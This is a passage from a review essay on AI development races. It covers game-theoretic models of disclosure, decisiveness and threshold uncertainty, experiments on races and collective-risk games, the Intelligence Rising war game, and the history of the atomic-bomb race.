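where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 1, a country with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time. If m is 20, it wins 88 percent of the time.

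Disclosure may show countries that they are far apart, in which case the leader can be careful and still expect to win, and the follower's efforts rarely matter. It may instead show that they are close, in which case each can win by being slightly less careful than the other. The table shows the chance of disaster implied by the model's payoffs at an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Countries level | Countries one unit apart |
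|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 | 89 percent | 4 percent |

In the upper right cell, the leader takes every precaution. The follower takes few, but it wins only 16 percent of the time. Greater decisiveness widens the difference between the two outcomes, which makes disclosure more of a gamble.

To find out which effect is larger on average, Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the information cases by simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Public capabilities were safer than private ones when decisiveness (m) was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. This is because more luck reduces the danger of open races more than that of secret ones. When two countries know they are level, a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning at a rate of m/4, so the reward for cutting corners falls in proportion to m. In a secret race, a country that knows it is weak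 expects to be well behind, and a little more luck barely changes its calculation. As in the earlier model, countries that do not know even their own capability are never in more danger than those that do.

Decisiveness is probably low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness suits the early stages and secrecy the last ones. A developer that can't tell how close the end is would find that advice hard to follow. Their model also assumes that both countries know the decisiveness of the race, m. They note that in reality a country might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, and that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could by itself raise the danger.

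The results also depend on the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. In an extension, both countries run risky tests during the race, so each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If the two contribute equally to overall safety, countries that know nothing about capabilities choose 45 percent less safety at the same level of enmity.

Seeing a rival's effort may have a different effect from seeing its ability. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), contestants choose their effort in turn, and total effort rises as they learn more about one another's choices. The model doesn't include danger, but if more effort means a faster race, the result suggests that publishing budgets and computing plans could speed up a race.

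### When nobody can be sure of winning

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models whether two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically useful thinking. Luck also matters in this model. Each state either pauses, which removes the danger from its own AI, or races, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning.

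In their equations, one state always wins, and σ determines how much the winner depends on luck, although they describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. σ is the inverse of decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10. The table applies their formulas to two states that start level and shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of what a safe victory is worth, before the states would pause.

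| Setting | Both pausing is an equilibrium | A state pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Little luck (σ = 0.1), winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More luck (σ = 0.2), winner takes all | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Little luck, loser still gets 30 percent | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures in each row, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on trust. Both figures fall when luck plays a larger role, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Against an equally advanced rival that pauses, racing raises that chance from 50 to 82 percent when luck plays a small role, but only to 68 percent when it plays a larger one.

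When the gap is known, one side may pause while the other races. If luck matters little and the lead is 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does. The follower keeps racing unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as victory is good. The follower wins only 18 percent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 3 percent, compared with 15 percent when both race.

This supports Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that a wide gap is safer, but neither model includes states that are unsure how wide the gap is. Roussel and colleagues expect that such doubt would make a moratorium easier to sustain, but they leave the question to later work. The states in their model also choose only once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

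### Hidden progress

When racers can respond to one another over time, seeing a rival's progress also lets each racer make its own restraint depend on the other's. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment and can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can support. Beyond that, both firms face a hazard that can permanently end their profits.

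In the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. In the pacing strategy, two level firms race until they reach the safety limit and then advance only as fast as safety research does. If they have gone slightly past the limit, they pause until safety research catches up. If they have gone far past it, they keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it.

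The hazard determines which strategies can last. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20 percent. Assume also that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm, and that the hazard is constant beyond the safety limit. Racing then adds half a year of extra progress every year. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (0.4 − 0.2) × 0.5, or 10 percentage points a year. If the rival races anyway, a firm's own extra progress adds 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 points, to its profit growth. The three regions are then as follows.

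| Hazard beyond the safety limit | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10 percent a year | Only racing |
| 10 to 20 percent a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20 percent a year | Pacing, and no longer racing at all times |

In the lowest region, both firms earn more by racing than by keeping to the safe speed, so neither paces. In the middle region, both would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Above 20 percent, even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by pacing for a while. Faster safety research also favours pacing. It makes each step less dangerous, which encourages racing, but it has a stronger effect in the other direction because it reduces how much ground a racer gains over a pacer.

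Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms see each other's new systems only after a delay, when the systems are released. A firm that agreed to pace could secretly race during the delay and build a lead that its rival could never close. With the same invented numbers and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, their formulas give the longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing.

| Hazard beyond the safety limit | Longest delay |
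|---|---|
| 11 percent a year | 6 months |
| 12 percent a year | 13 months |
| 15 percent a year | 3.1 years |
| 18 percent a year | 7.1 years |

At hazards of 20 percent or more, pacing can be an equilibrium however long detection takes, but whenever there is a delay, racing together is always an equilibrium too. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. But in *Racing to Ruin* they found that faster detection does not always help, because it can also tempt firms to wait for each other to stop.

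In this model, hidden systems bring neither profits nor danger until they are released. That assumption fits recursive self-improvement badly, because AI companies use their newest systems for research before releasing them. A company could cross the threshold with a system that no rival had seen.

The models seem to differ on openness largely because they allow racers different responses to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only makes cutting corners more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, but only if they can see it. Openness therefore looks most useful when racers can use it to enforce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also know exactly where the safety limit is and how dangerous it is to pass it. If the true hazard were 15 percent a year but both firms believed it was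 8 percent, they would race no matter how clearly they could see each other.

### A near finish and a distant one

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) vary how many rounds of work two developers need to reach AI supremacy, which brings a prize of 10,000. Along the way, the developers share an income of 4 a round. A safe developer pays 1 a round for precautions. An unsafe one works 50 percent faster, but in the example below it has a 60 percent chance of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It also has a 10 percent chance each round that others discover its conduct, which costs it that round's income. These are the average payoffs per round to one developer.

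| Own conduct and rival's conduct | Finish 100 rounds away | Finish 1,000,000 rounds away |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 | 1.01 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 61 | 0.87 |
| Both unsafe | 31 | 0.80 |

When the finish is near, each side earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were safe. Being safe earns more when the finish is far away, again whatever the rival does, because the prize is spread over so many rounds that ordinary income matters more.

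Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy whoever was doing best. When the finish was near, unsafe conduct took over unless the chance of a setback was above 78 percent, although safe conduct was better for the group whenever that chance was above 33 percent. When the finish was distant, safe conduct usually prevailed. If setbacks were also unlikely, developers were more cautious than was best for the group, because faster work would have brought larger benefits.

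Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator need only know whether the finish will come early or late, not exactly when. In their model, though, the developers already know which it is. Things change if developers have to guess and they judge their options by average payoff per round, the measure Han and colleagues use. Against a safe rival, being unsafe gains about 10 a round if the finish is near and loses about 0.14 if it is far, so a 2 percent chance that the finish is near would be enough to make unsafe conduct the better bet. Good evidence that the finish was far away would lead such developers to act safely, while evidence that it was near would change nothing, since they would already be acting unsafely. Han and colleagues also mention that talk about how close the finish is might influence the race.

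A near finish need not make racers reckless. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that develop AI at either a steady or an accelerated pace. In each round there is a fixed chance that artificial general intelligence arrives, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Until then, both countries earn income from ordinary AI. If each country has to choose one pace and keep it, the steady pace is an equilibrium when

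odds of arrival × (gain from accelerating − cost of catastrophe) < extra income from the steady pace

The odds of arrival are the chance of arrival this round divided by the chance of no arrival. A closer threshold raises these odds, which magnifies the term in brackets. A closer threshold therefore strengthens the case for racing if the gain is larger than the cost, and the case for restraint if the cost is larger.

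For example, suppose accelerating improves a country's expected share of the prize by 30.

| Cost of catastrophe | Extra income per round from the steady pace | 5 percent chance of arrival per round | 20 percent chance of arrival per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | Steady pace can last | Racing |
| 40 | −1 | Racing | Steady pace can last |

In the upper row, good income from careful work keeps the countries from accelerating until the prize is close. In the lower row, they accelerate for income while the danger is remote and have a reason to stop when the finish is near, but each will stop only if it expects the other to. The countries in this model agree on the costs and know the odds of arrival, which stay the same every round. The model therefore compares races at different distances from the finish, but doesn't show how one race changes as its finish approaches.

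### Measuring the distance

None of these models compares racers who know how far away the line is with racers who don't. A simple example shows what such a comparison would depend on. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the line is either far or near, with a 30 percent chance that it is near. Racers who know that it is far are careful and run a 2 percent risk of disaster. Racers who know that it is near rush to get there first and run a 40 percent risk. A perfect measurement, which every racer sees and believes, then gives an average risk of

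0.7 × 2 percent + 0.3 × 40 percent = 13.4 percent

Whether that is an improvement depends on how the racers behave when they don't know how close the threshold is. Measurement raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points if they would otherwise run an 8 percent risk, and lowers it by 11.6 points if they would otherwise run a 25 percent risk. The table shows one way each figure could come about.

| Racers | Risk if the line is far | Risk if it is near | Average risk |
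|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, and careful as if it were far | 2 percent | 22 percent | 8 percent |
| Ignorant, and rushing as if it were near | 18.6 percent | 40 percent | 25 percent |
| Perfectly informed | 2 percent | 40 percent | 13.4 percent |

The measurement does harm in the 30 percent of cases where it sets off a rush among careful racers, but if the racers are already rushing, it does good in the 70 percent of cases where it shows that they can slow down. The developers in the calculation based on Han and colleagues' payoffs were already rushing, because a 2 percent chance of a near finish was enough to make them rush.

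The general rule concerns the shape of a curve. Let R(q) be the average risk that racers run when they believe, correctly on average, that there is a chance q that the line is near. A perfect measurement replaces R(0.3) with

0.7 × R(0) + 0.3 × R(1)

On a graph of R against q, this average lies on the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. If the curve is convex, it lies below that line and ignorance is safer. A convex curve means that racers hardly react to the possibility that the threshold is near until they are almost sure of it. If the curve is concave, it lies above the line and measurement is safer, because even a slight possibility is enough to make racers rush. The same holds for imperfect measurements, which raise or lower racers' belief without making them certain.

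The curve for racers who switch abruptly from care to haste has a jump in it, so it is neither convex nor concave. Suppose they start out careful and rush once they think the threshold is more likely near than far, and that the measurement is right only 80 percent of the time. A warning raises their estimate of the chance that it is near from 30 to 63 percent, so they rush, and an all-clear lowers it to 10 percent. The average risk is 14.6 percent, which is worse than with no measurement or a perfect one, because false warnings make them rush when the threshold is far away. If the racers had been rushing from the start, the same measurement would have reduced their risk from 25 to 14.6 percent, provided that an all-clear persuaded them to slow down.

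These results change if racers who learn that the line is near decide to stop, as they might if they saw it as a disaster line. Suppose that stopping leaves a 3 percent risk. The average risk with perfect measurement is then

0.7 × 2 percent + 0.3 × 3 percent = 2.3 percent

which is lower than either kind of ignorant racer could manage. Racers might stop only some of the time, since each has to trust that the others are stopping too. If news of a near line led them to stop with probability p and to rush otherwise, the average risk in percent would be 13.4 − 11.1p. Compared with careful ignorance, measurement would make the race safer only if p were above 49 percent. Compared with ignorant racers who were already rushing, it would make the race safer even if they never stopped.

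## Experiments and war games with human players

The racers in these models work out their best moves exactly, which real people may not do. Economists and psychologists have therefore paid volunteers to compete in small races and to steer groups away from hidden disasters. Others have run war games about AI with officials and researchers.

### Races to a visible finish

Theory mostly predicts that rivals spend the most when they are level, and that a follower who falls too far behind gives up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested both predictions on 94 people in Montreal. Each person ran ten races against randomly chosen opponents. The first to reach 16 points won 5 Canadian dollars, and tied players split the prize. In each round a player could buy nothing, one point for 5 cents or two points for 20 cents, and both players got a bonus point if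 both bought something. Players could see each other's scores and spending throughout.

In equilibrium, players who are level both buy two points every round. A player who starts two or more points behind quits at once, and the leader then buys one point at a time. The table shows how many points people actually bought per round. At least one player started 16 points from the finish in the long races, and at least one started 8 points from it in the short races.

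| Position | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order was as predicted, but followers gave up much less readily than the theory predicts, and leaders kept spending to stay ahead of them. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of their races, so most of the followers' effort to catch up was wasted.

The theory predicts that spending depends only on the gap between the players, not on the distance to the finish. People spent slightly more per round in the short races, although this depended partly on which length they played first. The long races still wasted more money, because expensive contests between level players lasted longer. Two level players who follow the theory lose 38 percent of their potential joint earnings when they start 16 points from the finish, and 17 percent when they start 8 points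 from it.

Earlier experiments fit the theory less well. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race in which luck affects progress. Leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap did not leave the leader racing alone. Players who were level did invest more near the end, but investment tended to rise with progress in general, so the approaching finish may not have been the reason.

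Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied contests in which players compete for one prize after another. In theory, small changes to the rules decide whether competition lasts or one player becomes an entrenched leader. The volunteers who played responded far less to the rules than the theory predicts, and in most versions an entrenched leader tended to emerge. An earlier version of the paper (2008) reported that investment was highest when rivals were close. A model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes explained the volunteers' behaviour well. Real racers would therefore probably change their behaviour more gradually than some models predict. In Dosis and Muthoo's model, for example, the follower quits at a prize of 32 and works flat out at 34.

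In another experiment, by Silipo (2005), players could share their research instead of competing. As Kassab and Xie describe it, players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. If AI companies behaved the same way, an agreement between them would be weakest when it mattered most. But Silipo's players faced no disaster at the end of the race, and the prospect of one might have given them a reason to keep cooperating.

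### An AI race with a random end

Players in those races could see the finish or knew that there was none. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a race whose end nobody could foresee. They recruited players online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player ran one of two companies developing a technology. In every round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won £2, and tied players split it.

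The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table gives one player's expected earnings at the 90 percent maximum in a nine-round race, the average length.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Player's expected earnings |
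|---|---|---|
| All safe | All safe | £1.18 |
| One unsafe, the rest safe | All safe | £1.99 |
| All unsafe | All unsafe | £0.14 |
| All safe | All unsafe | £0.11 |

One unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who makes none, and it brings only a 10 percent risk of a setback. Each player therefore gains by making one more unsafe choice than the other. This holds until nearly all their choices are unsafe, by which point both have lost most of what they could have earned.

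Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han made before collecting the data did not hold: that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, would influence how often they chose unsafe development.

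The rival's previous choice was a much better predictor of what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development roughly doubled after the rival had chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern while exploring the data, and it does not prove that one choice caused the next, because both players were reacting to the whole history of the race.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker, although the paper's title features this claim. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another.

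The players did not know when the race would end, but they knew the exact odds, as racers do in a memoryless model. Fernández Domingos and Han gave everyone the same odds, so their experiment cannot show whether knowing the end would have led people to choose more safely. The setback also hurt only the winner. A company whose rival might cause a disaster for everyone has more to fear from that rival's unsafe choices, and might try to strike a deal instead of copying those choices.

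### Groups near a dangerous threshold

Climate researchers have built games in which players must give up money to keep their group on the safe side of a threshold, much as AI companies would have to give up speed. Everyone shares the danger and nobody gains by crossing it, so these games resemble a race towards a disaster threshold.

Milinski and colleagues designed the original version in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six people got €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing it, depending on the experimental condition.

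A fair share was €20, which left each player with €20. If nobody paid anything, each could expect to keep €36 when the risk was 10 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €4 when it was 90 percent. Paying was clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk, and even then only about half of the groups reached the target, although they knew from the start exactly what it was. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed it by a small margin, so they paid most of the cost and still faced the risk.

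Later experiments made the threshold uncertain. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested uncertainty about how much damage a catastrophe would do separately from uncertainty about where the threshold lay. Groups still cooperated when the damage was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) had given a theoretical reason why players can cooperate when they know the threshold. If everyone knows the group needs one more payment to be safe, a player who withholds it saves a little but makes the catastrophe certain. The player therefore pays, even when unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. In Barrett's phrase, nature enforces the agreement, so no court or inspector has to. The players still need to trust one another, because nobody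 has a reason to pay if everyone expects the group to fail.

When players don't know exactly where the threshold is, withholding a payment makes catastrophe only slightly more likely. A player who withholds keeps all the money saved but bears only a share of the added risk, so players are tempted to let others pay.

### How narrow the uncertainty must be

The theory implies that groups can cope with uncertainty up to some point but not beyond it. To test this, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed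 a target for the group and made a nonbinding pledge of how much they would contribute.

With a threshold of 150, a fair share was all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. In other versions the students knew only a range centred on 150, with every value in it equally likely. Suppose a group will reach the top of its range if one student buys a last expensive chip. Skipping it saves that student €0.95, the price minus the student's own share of the benefit. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 divided by the width of the range. The student should therefore buy the chip if

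€15 ÷ width of the range > €0.95

which means that the range must be narrower than 15.8 chips. This is the same kind of comparison that Fudenberg and Koh's firms make between the profit from another step and the hazard it adds.

| Possible thresholds | Expected loss to a student who skips the last chip | Groups that reached certain safety | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
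| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18 percent |

Cooperation broke down between a width of 10 and a width of 20, as the theory predicted. In the second row, the six groups that did not contribute enough to guarantee safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. In the next two rows, no group escaped. Yet every group would have done best by contributing enough to reach the top of its range. Even in the last row, withholding a chip saved one student €1 but cost the group of ten €2 in total.

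How precisely AI developers must locate the self-improvement threshold depends on the stakes, so the 3 percent margin need not apply to them. If each student had stood to lose €30, the dividing line would have been about 32 chips, and groups facing ranges of 20 or 30 would have had a reason to cooperate. A prize for speed narrows the permissible range. If every skipped chip had also brought the student €2 of prize money, the dividing line would have dropped to about 5 chips, and even the range from 145 to 155 would have been too wide.

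AI companies face both a larger loss and a larger prize, so the experiment doesn't show which side of the line they are on. They also know much less than the students did. Published estimates of r don't settle whether a threshold exists, and there are no agreed odds for where it would be. It is unclear how much this extra ignorance matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some experiments find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds of each possible threshold, while others find no significant difference.

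### A warning halfway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's students made one decision with fixed information. A developer would more likely start out ignorant and learn along the way. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a test of this situation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played Milinski's game with $40 each, and a group that fell short of the threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Players could announce non-binding targets and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

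Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90 percent |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30 percent |
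| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40 percent |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70 percent |

The narrow warning partly worked. Contributions jumped as soon as it arrived, and over the second half of the game they were clearly higher than in groups that got no warning. The number of groups that reached $120 did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but there were only ten groups of each kind. A payment of $22 each would have guaranteed safety after the narrow warning, but only two of the ten groups contributed enough.

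The wide warning had no reliable effect. It may even have left people worse off than they realised, because it ruled out the low thresholds they might have met by luck. A group that paid the average amount had a 42 percent chance of safety with no warning, 35 percent after the wide warning and 68 percent after the narrow one.

Early ignorance did not prevent these groups from cooperating later, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to measure the distance to the self-improvement threshold in time. But the groups did not expect the warning. Companies that expected a reliable measurement next year might race until it arrived, and by then they might be close to the threshold.

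People in these games were also more generous than self-interest predicts. Groups that got no warning paid $101 in total, while purely selfish players would have paid about $11. A company that answers to investors may be less generous, but its managers have years to negotiate, and talking seems to help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which rich players began by paying nothing and poor players by paying the maximum. Letting everyone announce pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of reaching the target, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference. In another experiment, by Milinski and colleagues, adding a target halfway through the game modestly improved the chance of reaching the final one.

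These players all agreed on the size of the loss, and the experimenters made sure they understood the rules. AI companies disagree about whether the danger is real. A group in which two of the six players thought the catastrophe was a myth would resemble the companies more closely and probably do worse.

### War games

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams representing governments and technology companies race to build radically transformative AI. Players can spy on a rival, lie to a government or start a war, whereas players in laboratory experiments can only spend or hold back. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical session as four teams, such as the United States, China, OpenAI and DeepSeek, playing for four to five hours. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports on a session in Paris with 12 former government officials,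 academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is based on an independent interviewer's conversations with the game's three lead facilitators. They recalled 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

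Teams commonly responded to a rival's progress with espionage. Cyberattacks were widespread, and theft of trained AI models or secret algorithms was among the most common events in the games. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, possibly in part because theft lets a follower catch up without doing the research.

The teams playing companies generally raced one another. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Companies usually sided with their home country, forming an American bloc and a Chinese bloc. Cooperation was hard to achieve and usually came only when a government imposed it, by partnering with companies in the United States or taking them over in China. Even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety, teams struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved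 some coordination between rivals.

The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. In patent-race models, followers can only quit or try harder. If a follower can also attack, a clear lead may be more dangerous than Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests, and publishing proof that one country is about to cross the threshold could provoke an attack. The facilitators said running the game had made them much more worried about direct military conflict over AI.

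This evidence is suggestive at best. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the patterns with words such as "often" and "generally" instead of counts, and people remember dramatic sessions more easily. The designers also decided how AI progresses in the game, and the moderator adjusts the odds of war. One of the game's stated purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so it is not surprising that catastrophe comes up. Players don't suffer the real consequences of losing, which may make them quicker to attack than a real government would be.

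There is also no comparison group. The teams that spied and broke agreements might have behaved the same way if they had known exactly how far their rivals had got. Organisers could test this by running the same scenario many times and showing every team's progress on a public board in half of the sessions.

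## Past weapons races with an unknown finish line

Unlike players in a war game, the governments that raced for nuclear weapons and missiles had to live with the outcome, and their files record what officials believed at the time. The wartime atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap are three American cases with especially full records. They are a poor sample, because people remember these races for how alarming and expensive they were, and a government that quietly decided not to race would have left fewer records.

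### The atomic bomb and the German programme

By 1942, American scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, traces the fear to the reputation of German physics, which they relied on because they had little usable intelligence about the German programme.

They were also unsure how to make the explosive. It had to be either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which forms when uranium spends months in a reactor. In December 1942, the project's leaders decided to build three large plants, each using a different method, because they expected at least one method to fail, though none did. General Leslie Groves, who was in charge of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945)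 that total spending had reached $1.49 billion by the end of March 1945, with 77 percent of it going on construction.

According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into an industrial programme. The United States committed itself to three plants at about the same time. Neither side knew how hard the problem was. German physicists also worried about an American bomb, as Plokhy describes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, but this did not lead to a crash programme.

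The evidence available to the Americans suggested that Germany was a serious competitor. Groves listed 1,200 tons of uranium that Germany had taken from Belgium, and 29 laboratories and 31 companies in 54 cities whose work had some connection with atomic energy. These figures measured the German programme's resources but gave little indication of its results. An outsider who judged an AI company by its chips and staff could misjudge its progress in the same way.

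To find out more, Groves sent a unit called the Alsos Mission into Europe behind the advancing Allied armies. Boris Pash, an army intelligence officer, commanded it, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit led its scientists. Pash reached Strasbourg on November 25, 1944, and the next day found six German scientists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They told him almost nothing, but they had left behind their letters and papers, mostly gossip between colleagues.

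According to Houghton, Goudsmit learned from these papers that Germany had not separated uranium-235 in any useful amount. As late as August 1944, its scientists had only recently begun reactor experiments and had not achieved the self-sustaining chain reaction that Fermi's team had produced in Chicago in 1942. Goudsmit judged that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

The Americans kept checking on Germany's progress. In December 1944, the intelligence agent Moe Berg attended a lecture in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to kill Heisenberg if Germany seemed close to a bomb, but he concluded that it was not.

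The news from Strasbourg relieved some of the pressure to speed up the Allied advance. General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, had asked whether the Allies should attack faster and accept heavier casualties to end the war before Germany had a bomb. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, replied that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if necessary. But work on the American bomb continued at full speed. In an April 1945 memorandum, Groves told Stimson that Germany no longer had any prospect of using an atomic bomb in the war, and that he expected to spend another $457 million by the end of June.

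### Why the Americans kept going

Groves gave Stimson two reasons. The bomb should shorten the war with Japan, which "is and was always expected to be" the target, and a continuing American lead would make the country safer afterwards. The claim that Japan was always the expected target may be too simple. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for use against Japan.

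Groves may also have seen the Soviet Union as a rival for some time. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who worked on the bomb at the project's Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words, but the Alsos Mission's history supports the idea that attention was shifting to the Soviets. Goudsmit thought the mission's work was finished after Strasbourg and wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, as Houghton shows, the government enlarged the mission in January 1945 and assigned it to keep German uranium, laboratories and scientists out of Soviet hands.

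Rotblat had joined the project to deter Hitler and began to doubt its purpose before the Strasbourg news. He reasoned that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were unlikely to be ahead. He was learning how hard the problem was from slow progress, as laboratories do in models where nobody knows the difficulty in advance. But he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

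Other scientists had joined because of Germany too. The reason they most often gave Rotblat for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. This is one man's impression, and he had reason to judge his colleagues harshly. In a 1963 interview with Fred Freed, Groves recalled a group of scientists who began objecting to the bomb's use only after Germany had surrendered.

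Rotblat's departure could hardly have changed other minds, because security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Unlike the rival firms in Moscarini and Squintani's model, his colleagues could learn nothing from his exit.

The timing also mattered, because by November 1944 the Americans had paid for most of the plants and were less than a year from a usable bomb. The same papers might have had more effect in December 1942, before construction began, although the war with Japan would still have been a reason to build. So the case shows only that good news about one rival did not stop a programme that was nearly finished and had acquired other purposes.

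### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949, the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Houghton writes that intelligence officials, scientists and political leaders had agreed that 1953 was the earliest likely date for a Soviet bomb. After overestimating Germany, they had underestimated the Soviet Union. Houghton blames the error on the break-up of the wartime intelligence organisation, which left scattered analysts to guess at Soviet progress from what the Americans and Germans had done.

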